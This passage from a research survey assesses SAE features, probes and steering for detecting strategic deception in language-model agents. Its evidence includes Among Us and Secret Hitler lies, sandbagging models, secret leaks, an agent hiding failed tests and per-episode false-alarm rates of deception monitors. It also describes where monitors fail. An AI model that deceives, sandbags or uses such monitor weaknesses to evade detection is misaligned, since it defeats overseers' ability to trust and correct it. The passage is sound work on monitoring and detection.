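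Splitting by token or turn does not rule out any of these. *The Neighbour's Label* (Amini, Chapariniya et al., 2026) measured the problem in dialogues, where the task was to predict the type of dialogue act in the next turn. Neighbouring examples share most of their text, and the label of one is the act just before the one to be predicted in the next. When the turn before a test turn was added to the training data with its label, a word-based classifier improved on turns that repeated the previous act and got worse on turns that changed it. In one collection, its score rose by 0.029 on turns that repeated the act and fell by 0.013 on turns that changed it. Only 13.5% of turns in that collection repeated the previous act, so the leak would have lowered the overall score slightly. Strategies last longer than dialogue acts. If an agent withholds something for ten turns in a row, nine of those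 turns have the same label as the turn before, and a leak would nearly always help. Of the 78 dialogue studies the paper reviewed, 4 reported splitting by window and 22 did not clearly state what they had split.

A single SAE feature has no weights to memorise neighbouring turns, but choosing it from a large dictionary can have the same effect. If one of the strategic episodes is about a hotel booking, a feature for hotels will be active on that episode's turns in both halves of a turn-level split, so its apparent link to strategy in the first half will show up again in the second. Counting turns also exaggerates the evidence. Sixteen episodes of 20 turns contain 320 turns, but if each episode has one strategy, there are only 16 labels.

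An episode and all its counterfactual rewrites and branches belong on the same side of the train-test split. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained a probe on pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. When a random split separated paired texts between the training and test sets, accuracy at one layer was 0.244, well below chance, because each test text closely resembled a training text with the opposite label. Keeping pairs together raised it to 0.56.

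Some overlap between training and held-out episodes is easy to miss. The 477 tasks in *AgentDecept* derive from 257 source tasks, and 393 of them share a source with at least one other, so a split by task would put the same user request in both the training and held-out sets many times. Researchers can measure whether such overlap matters. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), 68% of test cases shared a rule with the training data, but leaving those cases out hardly changed the overall AUROC (0.962 compared with 0.956). In one subject area it fell from 0.909 to 0.731, although only 31 cases remained there.

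### Perfect scores by chance

Suppose a researcher has eight strategic and eight honest episodes and looks for a feature that is more active on every strategic episode than on any honest one. For a feature that has nothing to do with the strategy, and has no ties, every way of distributing the eight strategic episodes among the 16 ranks is equally likely. The number of ways is

16! / (8! × 8!) = 12,870

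and only one of them puts all eight strategic episodes on top. A dictionary of 32,768 such features would therefore contain, on average,

32,768 / 12,870 ≈ 2.5

features that separate the episodes perfectly. This average holds even if the features are correlated. If they are independent, the probability of finding at least one is 92%. A researcher who also accepts features that are lower on every strategic episode doubles the average to 5, and trying several pooling rules raises it further.

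| Episodes of each kind | Perfect features expected among 32,768 | Among 262,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 0.012 | 0.10 |

Real dictionaries will give somewhat different numbers, since many features are inactive on most episodes and leave ties at zero.

Testing on new episodes quickly identifies features that did well by luck. If three such features are tested on a second set of eight strategic and eight honest episodes, the probability that any of them separates the two groups perfectly again by luck is about 1 in 4,300. But a feature that tracks stock phrases of concealment would pass the second test as easily as the first, because the phrases recur in new episodes.

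Yen's results show that an arbitrary direction can also score well without luck of this kind. A language model had split biographies containing a deliberately altered year into separate claims. In 108 claims it restored the true year, and in 62 it copied the altered one. If scores were independent of the label, 95% of AUROCs on a sample of this size would fall between about 0.41 and 0.59. The AUROCs of random directions in the model's last layer ranged from 0.09 to 0.91. Shuffling the labels would not have revealed this problem. That test gave a p-value of 0.0005, the lowest it could return, because the two kinds of claim had different activations. The activations differed so much that many directions separated the two kinds, including arbitrary ones.

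For an SAE feature, the equivalent comparison is with other features from the same dictionary that are active about as often. If a tenth of them separate strategic from honest episodes as well as the chosen feature does, the score is evidence that the episodes differ, but only weak evidence that the feature's name is accurate.

### Roles in Among Us

In the game Among Us, most players are crewmates doing tasks on a spaceship, and a few impostors try to kill them without being caught. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had language models play a text version with five crewmates and two impostors. The prompts explained the rules but gave no examples of deception. GPT-4o-mini rated each step for both lying and deception, so an impostor's true but misleading statement could count as deceptive but not as a lie.

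They trained linear probes on the open model Phi-4, using general datasets unrelated to the game. A probe trained on one of these, a set of contrasting pairs, reached an AUROC of 0.99 for deception in the game and 0.94 for lying.

The SAE features came from Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were tested on whether they predicted if a player was an impostor or a crewmate. These ten were chosen from the features that differed most between answers written under instructions to pretend to be honest and answers written under instructions to pretend to be dishonest.

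| Feature name | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud, or deceptive behavior | 0.675 |
| Descriptions of deceptive or misleading claims in harmful content | 0.638 |
| The assistant explaining its inability to deceive | 0.526 |
| Four other features about honesty or factual information | 0.500 |
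| Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

Only ten features reached the test, and they were selected on different data, so the two highest scores are unlikely to be due to chance. However, the features' names did not reliably indicate how they would score. Four features scored exactly 0.500, as would a feature that was inactive on every example. The last of the ten would score 0.818 with its direction reversed, which is why the researcher has to fix the direction in advance. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this feature responds to the analysis of deception, which would fit crewmates, who spend meetings working out who is lying.

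The larger problem is that the system prompt contains the label. An impostor's prompt begins with a statement that the player is an impostor and ends with a list of the impostors' names, so a text search for the opening statement would separate the roles perfectly. Scoring only the activations on the words a player speaks does not remove the cue, because attention carries information about the role from the prompt into those activations. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their methods might be detecting words associated with the roles.

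The probe's two scores are compatible with this explanation. Take a detector that gives every impostor step the value 1 and every crewmate step the value 0. Crewmates almost never lie, so when the detector is used to predict lying, its AUROC is

1 − f / 2

where f is the share of the non-lying steps that belong to impostors. An AUROC of 0.94 needs f to be 12%. If all seven players take equally many steps, that happens when about a third of the impostors' steps contain no lie. For deception, where nearly all impostor steps could count as positive, the same detector could reach 0.99. A probe that knew only who the impostors were might therefore have produced both results.

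Comparing impostors' deceptive statements with their truthful ones would test this directly, since both come from players with the same role and system prompt. The game contains both kinds of statement because impostors sometimes tell the truth to gain trust. The comparison would still need a text-only baseline, since false alibis and accusations have their own vocabulary.

### Deception features that stayed inactive

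*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gave models the transcript of a game based on Secret Hitler, in which two parties compete and the model is secretly the leader of one of them, the Fascists. The transcript stops in the sixth round, when the other players ask the model to reveal its party. Telling the truth would probably lose it the game. All 38 models tested lied at least once, though the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30.

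The researchers then examined Gemma 2 SAE features whose automatic labels mentioned deception. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the lies, but one labelled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active.

Naming features from their strongest examples probably explains much of this failure, because those examples can be texts about deception, such as news reports about misinformation or stories about betrayal. A player who lies by answering "I am a Liberal" doesn't mention deception, and an honest player could give the same answer word for word. The labels may have described the features' topics accurately, and the mistake may have been to expect a topic feature to respond to an act. DeLeeuw and colleagues also consider that deception may be spread over many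 features, so that no single one represents it.

The secrecy feature is not yet a success either. Every player in the game has a hidden party, so a feature for secrets could be active throughout. It would be evidence of lying only if it were less active when the leader tells the truth.

A second experiment selected features by their activations instead of their labels. The researchers ran Llama 3.3 70B on 149 prompts that offered a chance to trade on inside information, and grouped the responses by whether the model made the trade, found it but held back, or refused. They then ranked about 65,000 features by the difference in mean activation between trading and refusing. The two groups formed visibly separate clusters in plots of the activations. The top features were labeled "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade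 execution code patterns".

DeLeeuw and colleagues interpret the clusters as a sign that SAE activations capture ethical decisions in this setting, but the feature names suggest that the activations may just reflect vocabulary. A response that makes a trade contains an order with a quantity and a stock, while a refusal is more likely to mention regulation, so word counts might well have separated the groups too. The ranking and the plots also used the same responses, so some of the separation could be due to chance, although differences this coherent in subject are unlikely to be pure luck.

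### Training stages in Diplomacy

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* used an indisputable label. The researchers trained Qwen3-235B to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and often break them, and looked for features that changed during training. Two training runs produced 6,400 trajectories, and the main analysis used 900 from the run that improved. The researchers scored each of the dictionary's features, about 262,000 in total, in eight ways by combining four pooling rules with two measures of correlation.

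Individual features were often too narrow to be interesting, so a language model discarded the uninteresting ones and grouped others with similar descriptions. One group combined four features related to Napoleon, empire and royal titles. These features became more active as the agent learned to speak like an emperor.

To validate the results, the researchers showed three language models a 250-token sample from early in training and another from late, and asked which was which. They repeated the question with a hypothesis such as "the agent increasingly adopts an imperial persona". Answers improved significantly with 26 of the 29 hypotheses based on feature groups (90%), 9 of the 20 based on single features (45%) and 3 of the 14 that a language model had written from summaries of the games (21%).

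In each pair behind the 90% figure, one sample came from text where the feature was active, so a judge who knew the hypothesis could look for the behaviour and choose that sample. This comparison tests whether the description fits the text and the trend has the right direction, but not whether the behaviour is common enough to recognise in an arbitrary passage. The samples also came from the same run that had suggested the hypotheses.

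People benefited less consistently. In a study with 32 participants and 18 hypotheses, knowing that the agent increasingly divided the map into spheres of influence raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, and knowing about its imperial persona raised it by 35. Knowing that it switched to foreign languages lowered accuracy by 28 points, partly because several pairs of samples contained no foreign language. The study collected 277 responses, only about 15 per hypothesis, so the individual figures are rough.

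One hypothesis in the automated test describes a strategy in the full sense, which is proposing pacts while secretly planning to attack the same powers. It came from the summaries, not the SAE, and its 27-percentage-point improvement was not statistically significant. A 250-token sample is poorly suited to detecting this strategy because the promise and the attack may be thousands of tokens apart.

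The comparison between the two training runs shows why the unit of splitting matters. A classifier using 20 features could tell which run a trajectory came from with an AUROC of at least 0.8 from the sixth batch of training, while the rewards did not diverge until the ninth. The researchers tested it by five-fold cross-validation at each step, so both runs appeared in the classifier's training and test data in every split. This shows that the runs differed, but testing whether the same features predict failure in general would require a third run, and probably many more, because with only one failed run, features that predict failure can't be separated from features that merely identify that run. Most of the signal came from one feature for correctly using the tool that ends a phase of the game, which the failing agent never learned to do.

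Diplomacy would be well suited to a test of strategy because the game's server records each player's orders. A researcher could collect promises not to attack, label each by whether the player's orders for that turn broke it, and compare a feature's activation on kept and broken promises. Some promises would be broken only because the player changed plans after making them, and the agents' private diaries might help to identify these cases.

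### Leaks in unseen scenarios

Raghav's experiment combines several controls that the games lack. Each probe was trained on five scenarios and tested on the sixth. For each call, meaning one request to the target model, the probe uses the activations at the last token before the model writes anything. The AUROC compared a leaking call only with other calls from the same scenario and round, so a probe could not raise its score by detecting the subject or the stage of the conversation.

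On Qwen3-32B, the probe's AUROC was 0.96 in unseen scenarios. A word-count classifier trained on the same examples scored 0.93, and a commercial text monitor with no training on the task scored 0.76. On the separate test episodes, which reused the training scenarios, the probe scored 0.98 and the classifier 0.96. Most of the probe's advantage over the monitor therefore came from having labelled examples. A text-only baseline trained and tested on the same split is needed to avoid crediting that advantage to the activations.

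The probe also predicted the agent's later behavior poorly. When Raghav retrained it to predict whether an episode would end in a leak, its AUROC was 0.53, and even one call before the leak it was only 0.75.

The probe responded more to the agent being about to disclose the secret than to its being about to break a rule, so it detected something closer to a behaviour than to a strategy. When Raghav replayed the leaking calls with a rule that permitted sharing the secret, the median score did not change. In new episodes, the probe flagged at least 97% of disclosures made just after the agent had read the secret, whether or not the rule allowed them. Among disclosures made at other times, it flagged 61% of the forbidden ones and 33% of the permitted ones. Raghav points out that nobody had pressed the agent in the permitted cases, so this difference could be due to pressure as much as to permission.

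### From alarms per turn to alarms per episode

*AgentDecept* tested its probes on replayed transcripts from a setting closer to office work, with one probe for each type of deception. Every token the agent wrote receives a score, and the highest becomes the score of the trajectory. These are the results on real Gemini trajectories:

| Target | Deceptive / other trajectories | AUROC | Detected at 1% | At 2% | At 5% |
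|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 37 / 295 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of the three types | 39 / 293 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The detection rates count trajectories, but the false positive rates of 1%, 2% and 5% count neutral turns, presumably turns without a misleading report. A monitor that scores every turn has many chances to raise a false alarm in one episode. Trajectories in the benchmark average 16 turns. If alarms on different turns were independent, a rate of 2% per turn would flag

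1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁶ ≈ 28%

of honest episodes. Suppose that 5% of episodes are deceptive. Among 1,000 episodes, the falsification probe would then detect 28 of the 50 deceptive ones and flag 262 of the 950 honest ones, so about one alarm in ten would be right.

| False positives per turn | Honest episodes flagged, if turns are independent | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 6% |
| 2% | 28% | 10% |
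| 5% | 56% | 9% |

If only 1% of episodes were deceptive, the 10% would fall to 2%.

Independence is a strong assumption, and the paper's own AUROC is hard to reconcile with it. In the first row, the monitor would flag 15% of honest episodes and 19% of deceptive ones, which is barely better than guessing. A detector with an AUROC of 0.979 cannot be that weak if, as the counts of 37 and 295 suggest, the AUROC compares whole trajectories by their highest score. Every deceptive trajectory below the threshold ranks below every honest trajectory above it, so

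share of deceptive missed × share of honest flagged ≤ 1 − AUROC

At the 2% threshold, the probe misses 43.2% of deceptive trajectories. It therefore flags at most 0.021 / 0.432, or about 5%, of honest trajectories. If 5% of episodes were deceptive, at least 38% of alarms would be correct, compared with 10% under independence.

Both calculations could be off. For the 5% figure to hold on the same trajectories, roughly 94 false alarms would have to fall in no more than 14 of the 295, or about seven in each, which would be unusually clustered. Alternatively, the neutral turns may include turns from deceptive trajectories or from the synthetic dialogues that the researchers added to the training data. Reporting the share of honest trajectories with at least one alarm would resolve the question.

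Raghav did report this share, which was 59% of the episodes where the target never leaked. The threshold flagged 5% of harmless calls, and episodes had a median of 23 scored calls, so if alarms were independent, about 69% of these episodes would have had at least one. The observed share was a little lower, because alarms tended to fall in the same episodes.

If an alarm stops the agent, the researcher should take the highest score in each honest episode and set the threshold at a value that few of these scores exceed. This makes detection much less sensitive. Raghav's ordinary threshold caught 82% of leaking calls, while one that allowed an alarm in about one refusing episode in 20 caught 26% of leaking episodes. Raghav chose the stricter threshold on the test episodes to illustrate the trade-off. A threshold chosen on the training episodes to meet the same one-in-20 limit flagged 29% of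 refusing test episodes, about six times the intended rate.

That failure is a reason for caution about the *AgentDecept* figures. The training data included real trajectories as well as synthetic dialogues, and the paper doesn't describe splitting the real ones into training and test sets. If the 37 deceptive trajectories were used to train the probes, new ones would probably be harder to detect. The sample is also small, so detecting 21 of 37 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 41% and 71%.

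### The most informative transfers

New episodes from the same game add little evidence if the roles, scenarios and outcomes come with the same words as before. The best test settings keep the strategy and change as much of the vocabulary as possible. If a feature still tracks the strategy there and the text-only baseline does not, wording is a much less likely explanation.

Deception without speech would be one such setting. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Among Us built in Minecraft, where players act as well as talk. It identifies 23 kinds of deceptive act, 11 of them non-verbal, such as pretending to do a task or fleeing after a kill. A researcher could choose a feature using spoken lies, then test whether it distinguishes faked tasks from real tasks done by the same model as a crewmate. The impostors also write a private line stating the purpose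 of some actions. That line would have to be left out of the context when computing activations, because it could put the deception into words that the feature responds to. The paper studied only behaviour, so nobody knows how well a feature would score on this test.

A game can't test whether probes transfer to new games if they were trained on data from it. *Telling FIBS* used the Among Us software to generate part of its training data, so a good score on Among Us would not show that its probes transfer to a new game.

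Another kind of transfer is to models that researchers have trained to follow a known strategy. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used deception probes to look for models that deliberately underperform. Probe scores were clearly raised on one such model, Cedar, across many evaluations. On another, Oak, scores were no higher when the model was underperforming than when a password had restored its full ability.

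In tic-tac-toe, the probes tended to indicate more deception when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered on purpose. A monitor that only had to decide which model to investigate would still have succeeded, but if the probes had been tracking strategy move by move, the deliberate blunders should have scored higher. A held-out test of a sequence-level feature should therefore compare scores between episodes and between turns within an episode, as well as between models.

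## Steering the feature and checking what the agent does

A feature that separates strategic from honest episodes may still not influence what the agent does. To test this, the researcher changes the model's activations along the feature's direction, lets the agent finish its task and compares its actions with those of an unmodified agent. The published experiments use directions from labelled text or from per-token SAEs, so they show how to run the test but not how a sequence-level feature would perform in it.

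### Layer, tokens and strength

If d is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, steering replaces the activation x(t) on token t with

x′(t) = x(t) + α d

where α sets the strength. Turn-averaged features suit this formula, because adding αd to every token of a turn raises the turn's average by exactly αd. The feature's usual activation on strategic spans is a sensible unit for α, since much larger values put the model in a state that it never reaches by itself.

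To remove a feature, the researcher subtracts its activation multiplied by d. A turn-averaged feature has no final value until the turn is complete, so while the agent is writing, the researcher has to subtract an estimate based on the tokens so far. The researcher can instead subtract everything along d, but this also removes other features' contributions along d.

An SAE's directions apply only at the layer it was trained on, so testing several layers requires an SAE for each. Computing directions from labelled text at every layer takes less compute. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) did this for Llama 3.3 70B in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* and found that steering towards honesty worked best around layer 26 of 80. They chose the layer, strength and tokens that raised honesty most while keeping at least 90% of the model's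 normal coherence score. The episodes used to choose these settings should be separate from those in the final test.

Whether steering changes an agent's behaviour can depend on which tokens are steered. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered an agent that could search the web, run code, read and write files, or ask the user for help. Adding a direction for autonomy to all tokens raised the number of tool calls other than questions to the user from 0.30 to 2.10 per scenario. Adding it only to the prompt raised the number to 1.16, while adding it only to generated tokens left it at 0.32. Yap concludes that the model commits to asking or acting while it processes the prompt. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed how models reason by steering only generated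 tokens, so Yap's finding doesn't hold for every behaviour or model. A researcher who sees no effect should therefore try steering other tokens before concluding that the direction has no influence.

The agent should then run complete episodes, since changing a sentence in turn 3 may not change what the agent does in turn 10. The researcher should measure behavior from the environment's records, such as votes, tool calls and changed files. For the coding agent that hides failed tests, the main measure would be whether its report agrees with the test log. Counting honest-sounding phrases would give a high score to a direction that only changes vocabulary.

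### Controls

| Control | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Random directions of the same size | Any disturbance of that size changes the behaviour |
| A direction for the associated words | Vocabulary alone produces the effect |
| Several strengths | The effect appears only as the model breaks down |
| Removal as well as addition | The agent can follow the strategy without the feature |
| Unrelated tasks | The agent has become less competent |

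Steering with random directions can have large effects. Luikham took scenarios in which Llama 3.1 70B had fabricated an answer without being told to, and steered the model away from deception. Directions from instructed deception made 97% of the answers honest, and directions from spontaneous deception made 86% honest, but six random directions also made 35% honest on average. Some of that 35% may be due to sampling, because a model that lied once in a scenario may tell the truth on a second attempt. Either way, comparing answers only before and after steering would have overstated the effect of the deception directions.

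For the word control, the researcher can use the model's output matrix, which has one row for each token. Adding a token's row to the final activations makes that token more likely. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, subtracted the row for a code-fence marker from the row for an opening brace. Gemma 2 2B normally put a fence around every piece of structured data, and adding this two-token direction in six late layers stopped the fencing completely. None of 100 random directions or ten directions built from irrelevant token pairs did so. For an SAE in a middle layer, a better word direction is the average difference in activations between honest reports with and without the cue words.

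Yap's results show why steering needs to be tested at several strengths. The autonomy direction worked at strengths 2 and 3, but at strength 5 the agent made no tool calls in any scenario. It also stopped asking the user for help, so counting only its questions would have made the broken agent look the most autonomous.

Removal is harder to interpret because an SAE may split one concept among several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that features whose directions resemble a probe's tend to steer about equally well. Removing one of them may change little because the others remain. If removing the whole group has no effect, the agent probably doesn't need those features to carry out the strategy.

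### Honesty steering in *Four Bridges*

Players in *Four Bridges* have 35 seconds to talk and another 35 to vote for a room. Each vote is public and final. Three or more players in one room score nothing, and players lose a point for entering the deadly room or failing to vote. For the steering experiment, Casey and colleagues made Qwen3.6-27B the informed player, with its reasoning mode turned off, and used three copies of Gemma 4 31B as the uninformed players.

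Herbster and colleagues built the honesty direction by contrasting honest and dishonest text, without an SAE. In each of 50 scenarios, the model played someone who had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user asked about it. Two versions of the prompt differed only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. They averaged the activations over each response, trained a linear classifier to separate honest responses from dishonest ones, and used the classifier's weights as the direction.

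Casey and colleagues steered only the tokens that looked dishonest. Let v be the honesty direction with length 1, and ρ the position of a token's activation along it. Then

x′ = x + (s − ρ) v if ρ is below the classifier's threshold, and x′ = x otherwise

s = μ + α σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest training responses along v. At layer 32, μ was 2.62 and σ was 0.55. Dishonest responses averaged −2.76, and the threshold was almost exactly zero. A strength of 0 therefore still moves dishonest-looking tokens to the honest average. These are the results, with 49 runs per condition:

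| Strength α | Position s | Deceptive runs | Mixed runs | Honest runs | Another player entered the deadly room | Informed player alone with food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | – | 86% | 6% | 8% | 92% | 80% |
| 0 | 2.6 | 67% | 16% | 16% | 80% | 76% |
| 12 | 9.2 | 35% | 24% | 41% | 69% | 71% |
| 24 | 15.8 | 4% | 29% | 67% | 12% | 35% |
| 36 | 22.4 | 0% | 8% | 92% | 0% | 27% |

Deception fell at every step, and so did the number of games in which someone entered the deadly room. The second measure comes from the game server, so it does not depend on how a judge reads the messages. The 95% Wilson interval for zero deceptive runs in 49 extends to about 7%, so the true rate may not be zero.

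The mixed runs complicate the result because they contain both honest and deceptive behaviour. At strength 24, the model often steered another player towards the deadly room before disclosing the danger. Although 4% of runs at that strength were classified as deceptive, a third included some deception when mixed runs are counted. At strength 36, there were still four such runs, or 8%, with an upper limit of about 19%.

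In the coherence checks, every vote registered, no game action failed and no message became repetitive, although one run at strength 36 contained an incorrectly formatted reply. But the software limited the agent's private thoughts to 300 characters, which probably hid some damage. When Casey and colleagues replayed a recorded game without this limit, the model at strength 36 repeated a block of four sentences for 976 tokens, and the block came back in 14 consecutive turns. Some damage is unsurprising, because strong steering had moved tokens 36 standard deviations beyond the honest average.

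The informed player's average score also fell, from 1.80 to 1.27. Most of this loss probably came from honesty rather than incompetence, because an agent that warns its rivals has to compete with them for the safe rooms. A version of the same model that other researchers had trained to be honest scored only 1.37 without steering, and it showed no repetition in the replay.

None of the conditions used a random direction or a direction that captures only wording. Random directions seem unlikely to produce such a regular fall in deception, but Luikham's 35% is a reason to measure their effect. A vocabulary effect is also unlikely, since the direction came from workplace conversations and worked in a game about rooms and apples. A more plausible alternative is that the direction makes the model disclose whatever its prompt contains, because honesty always meant revealing a fact from the prompt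 in the training scenarios, and it means the same in the game.

Steering an uninformed player would help distinguish these explanations. If that player started warning others about a room it knew nothing about, the direction would be producing warnings rather than honesty. Giving the informed player a second, harmless secret would test whether steering makes it disclose everything.

Herbster and colleagues also steered Llama 3.3 70B when it played the impostors in *Among Us*, and the other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95%. The same method lowered the model's scores on general benchmarks, so the impostors may have lost partly because they played worse. A gentler method, which pushes each token in proportion to how dishonest it looks, preserved the model's abilities better and raised the other players' win rate to 80%. Counting false alibis and failed kills separately would show how much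 of the change came from honesty.

### Five traits that did not change separately

Yap's experiment used SAE features to steer a working agent, though the features were per-token ones. It covered autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks and deference. For each trait, Yap wrote prompts meant to bring it out or suppress it, recorded the SAE features at the last token and trained a linear model to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The steering direction was then a weighted sum of the features' directions:

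v = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

For autonomy, 48 features accounted for half of the direction's squared length, so a successful steering result supports the combination of features but not the name given to any one of them.

The agent ran 50 scenarios in each of 36 conditions, one of them unsteered. The table gives changes in standard deviations (Cohen's d) at steering strength 2. It omits Yap's measure of deference, which is the exact reverse of the first column.

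| Direction | Runs with no question to the user | Other tool calls | Number of turns | Share of calls that run code or write files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk-taking | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

All five directions made the agent ask fewer questions, including the one for deference, which should have made it ask more. The persistence direction made the agent stop sooner. Yap concludes that they all mainly move the agent along one axis, from asking to acting, even though the directions are almost at right angles to each other.

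Some of this common effect may come from damage to the model. The measure equals 1.29 when no run contains a question, and a run with no tool calls counts as a run without questions. The persistence and risk-taking directions reached this value while adding few other tool calls. All the steered conditions used trait directions, so the experiment cannot show whether a random direction of the same size would also have stopped the questions.

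Which tools the agent called is better evidence that the directions differ. With the autonomy direction, 48% of the agent's calls ran code, which the unsteered agent never did. With the tool-use direction at strength 3, 88% of calls were web searches. A feature named "persistence" would still fail its test, because a persistent agent should keep trying after a setback, and this agent took fewer turns.

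### Features chosen for their effect on words

Fang and colleagues developed a method called SAE-Steering to control five reasoning strategies, including planning, backtracking and checking an answer using a different approach. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on the last layer of each of two reasoning models. They selected features in two stages.

In the first stage, Fang and colleagues looked for features that promote keywords of the strategy, such as "another" for checking by a different route. A feature's effect on a word is the dot product of the feature's direction d and the word's output vector u. They listed the ten words that each feature promoted most and kept the feature if at least two were keywords with an effect above 0.1, which removed more than 99% of the features. In the second stage, they steered with each remaining feature for 512 tokens on 50 competition problems.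 A language model judged whether the steered text showed the strategy more explicitly than the unsteered text, and they selected the feature with the highest success rate.

On new problems, steering with the chosen features succeeded in 76% of cases in mathematics and 87% in science. As a control, Fang and colleagues directly raised the probability of the keywords, and this succeeded in 41% and 49% of cases, respectively. They conclude that the features encode more than keywords. In their example, the control made a model write "another value" and keep testing numbers, while steering with the feature made it write "Alternatively" and look for a new approach.

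However, steering after the last layer can work only through words. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the model's score for a word becomes

u · (x + αd) = u · x + α (u · d)

so the direction gives each word a fixed bonus or penalty at every step. No later layer reads the changed activations. The direction can affect the model's subsequent reasoning only by changing which words it writes, which the model then reads and follows. The advantage over the control shows that a learned adjustment to the whole vocabulary works better than promoting a short list of keywords. It does not show that the feature represents a decision to change approach.

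Fang and colleagues also found effective features in the middle layers of one model, where steering could affect later computation, but they had selected those features by the same keyword rule. If researchers choose features because they produce the words of a strategy, a judge finding more of that strategy in the text is only weak evidence that the features represent the strategy itself. Ma and colleagues make a similar objection. A stricter test would prevent the model from writing the keywords during steering and check whether it still changed its approach.

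Words can change what a model does. Fang and colleagues took wrong solutions, added "wait" at the end and let two models continue. On a set of mathematics problems, this led to a correct answer for 21% of one model's errors and 18% of the other's. Steering during the continuation raised the rates to 33% and 24%. Averaged over three datasets, the gain from steering was 7 percentage points. Counting corrected answers is a better outcome measure than a judge's impression, but the test included only wrong solutions, so it could not show how often steering spoils a correct one.

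Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B with three features that had ranked highest for reasoning, adding each at twice its maximum activation. They measured accuracy on AIME (a mathematics competition) and GPQA (difficult science questions).

| Feature | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Accuracy stayed the same or fell. Two of the GPQA scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that the model often gave no usable answer. Ma and colleagues tested only this one strength and no random directions, so the steering may have been too strong. They also warn against using accuracy to judge whether a feature encodes reasoning, because adding a word can improve accuracy. A model can also backtrack more often and still get the answer wrong, so counting how often it abandons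 a plan would be a more direct measure.

### Detection without control, and control without detection

A feature that fails to steer may still track the strategy. Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B questions about real and invented places, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is. One SAE feature was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to 50 times did not make the model decline to answer more often. The average difference in activations between the two groups gave a direction that separated them perfectly, but adding that direction made the model invent more answers. The SAE feature came from layer 22 of 26, so few later layers remained for the change to affect. A similar feature in an earlier layer might have had more effect.

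*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) helps explain such failures by distinguishing input features, which respond to particular text, from output features, which change what the model writes. A feature can do one well and the other badly. One input feature responded strongly to the word "primary", but strong steering with it only made the model repeat "school". A name based on a feature's most active examples describes what the feature responds to, so it is a poor guide to what steering will do.

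Yap reports a similar gap for risk-taking. Linear models using the same SAE explained about 79% of the variation in both risk-taking and tool use, but Yap found that only the tool-use direction redirected the agent's behaviour. The evidence for this contrast is only suggestive. At strength 2, the two directions changed the number of other tool calls by 0.62 and 0.26 standard deviations, and with 50 scenarios each figure has a margin of error of about 0.4.

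Luikham found, by contrast, that a probe at the last token of the prompt could barely detect spontaneous deception, but steering worked best with directions computed at that token. On prompts that only gave the model an incentive, a judge's average score for fabrication was 6 out of 100 without steering, 46 with the direction from spontaneous deception, and 85 with the direction from instructed deception.

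This can happen because two groups of prompts can overlap too much for a probe to classify individual cases while their averages still differ in a direction that affects the answer. Steering pushes much further along that direction than the prompts themselves vary. The direction from instructed deception may also carry part of the instruction to deceive, so adding it would work like adding the instruction to the prompt.

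A feature can be a good monitor even if steering with it doesn't change what the agent does. For example, if steering with a "withholding information" feature has no effect on what the agent discloses, the researcher can still claim that the feature tracks withholding, provided the matched comparisons support it. A direction that steers the agent well may still be a poor monitor.

### Tracing an effect across turns

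Steering shows what happens at the end of an episode but not the intermediate steps that led to the change. Attribution graphs estimate those steps. Each node is an active feature, and each link is an estimate of how much one feature contributed to another. Der and colleagues built the graphs from turn-averaged features, with one node for each feature in each turn at four layers. Built this way, the graph of a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens has about 5,000 possible nodes, compared with 128,000 when every token has its own nodes.

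The strength of a link from feature A in one turn to feature B at a later layer, in the same turn or a later one, is

activation of A × average over A's turn of (d_A · g(t))

where d_A is A's direction and g(t) measures how sensitive B is to a small change at token t. More precisely, g(t) is the gradient of B's average value before the encoder sets small values to zero. A strong link therefore needs both an active source and a target that is sensitive to it.

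In one 14-turn conversation, a chatbot went from refusing a user's requests to complying and finally to repeating itself. Der and colleagues started from a feature for repetitive text and traced links back to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and from there to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. A graph built from per-token features led instead to features named "chemical compound names" and "JSON". Der and colleagues assembled the path by hand for this one conversation, and interpreting it depends on the features being named correctly.

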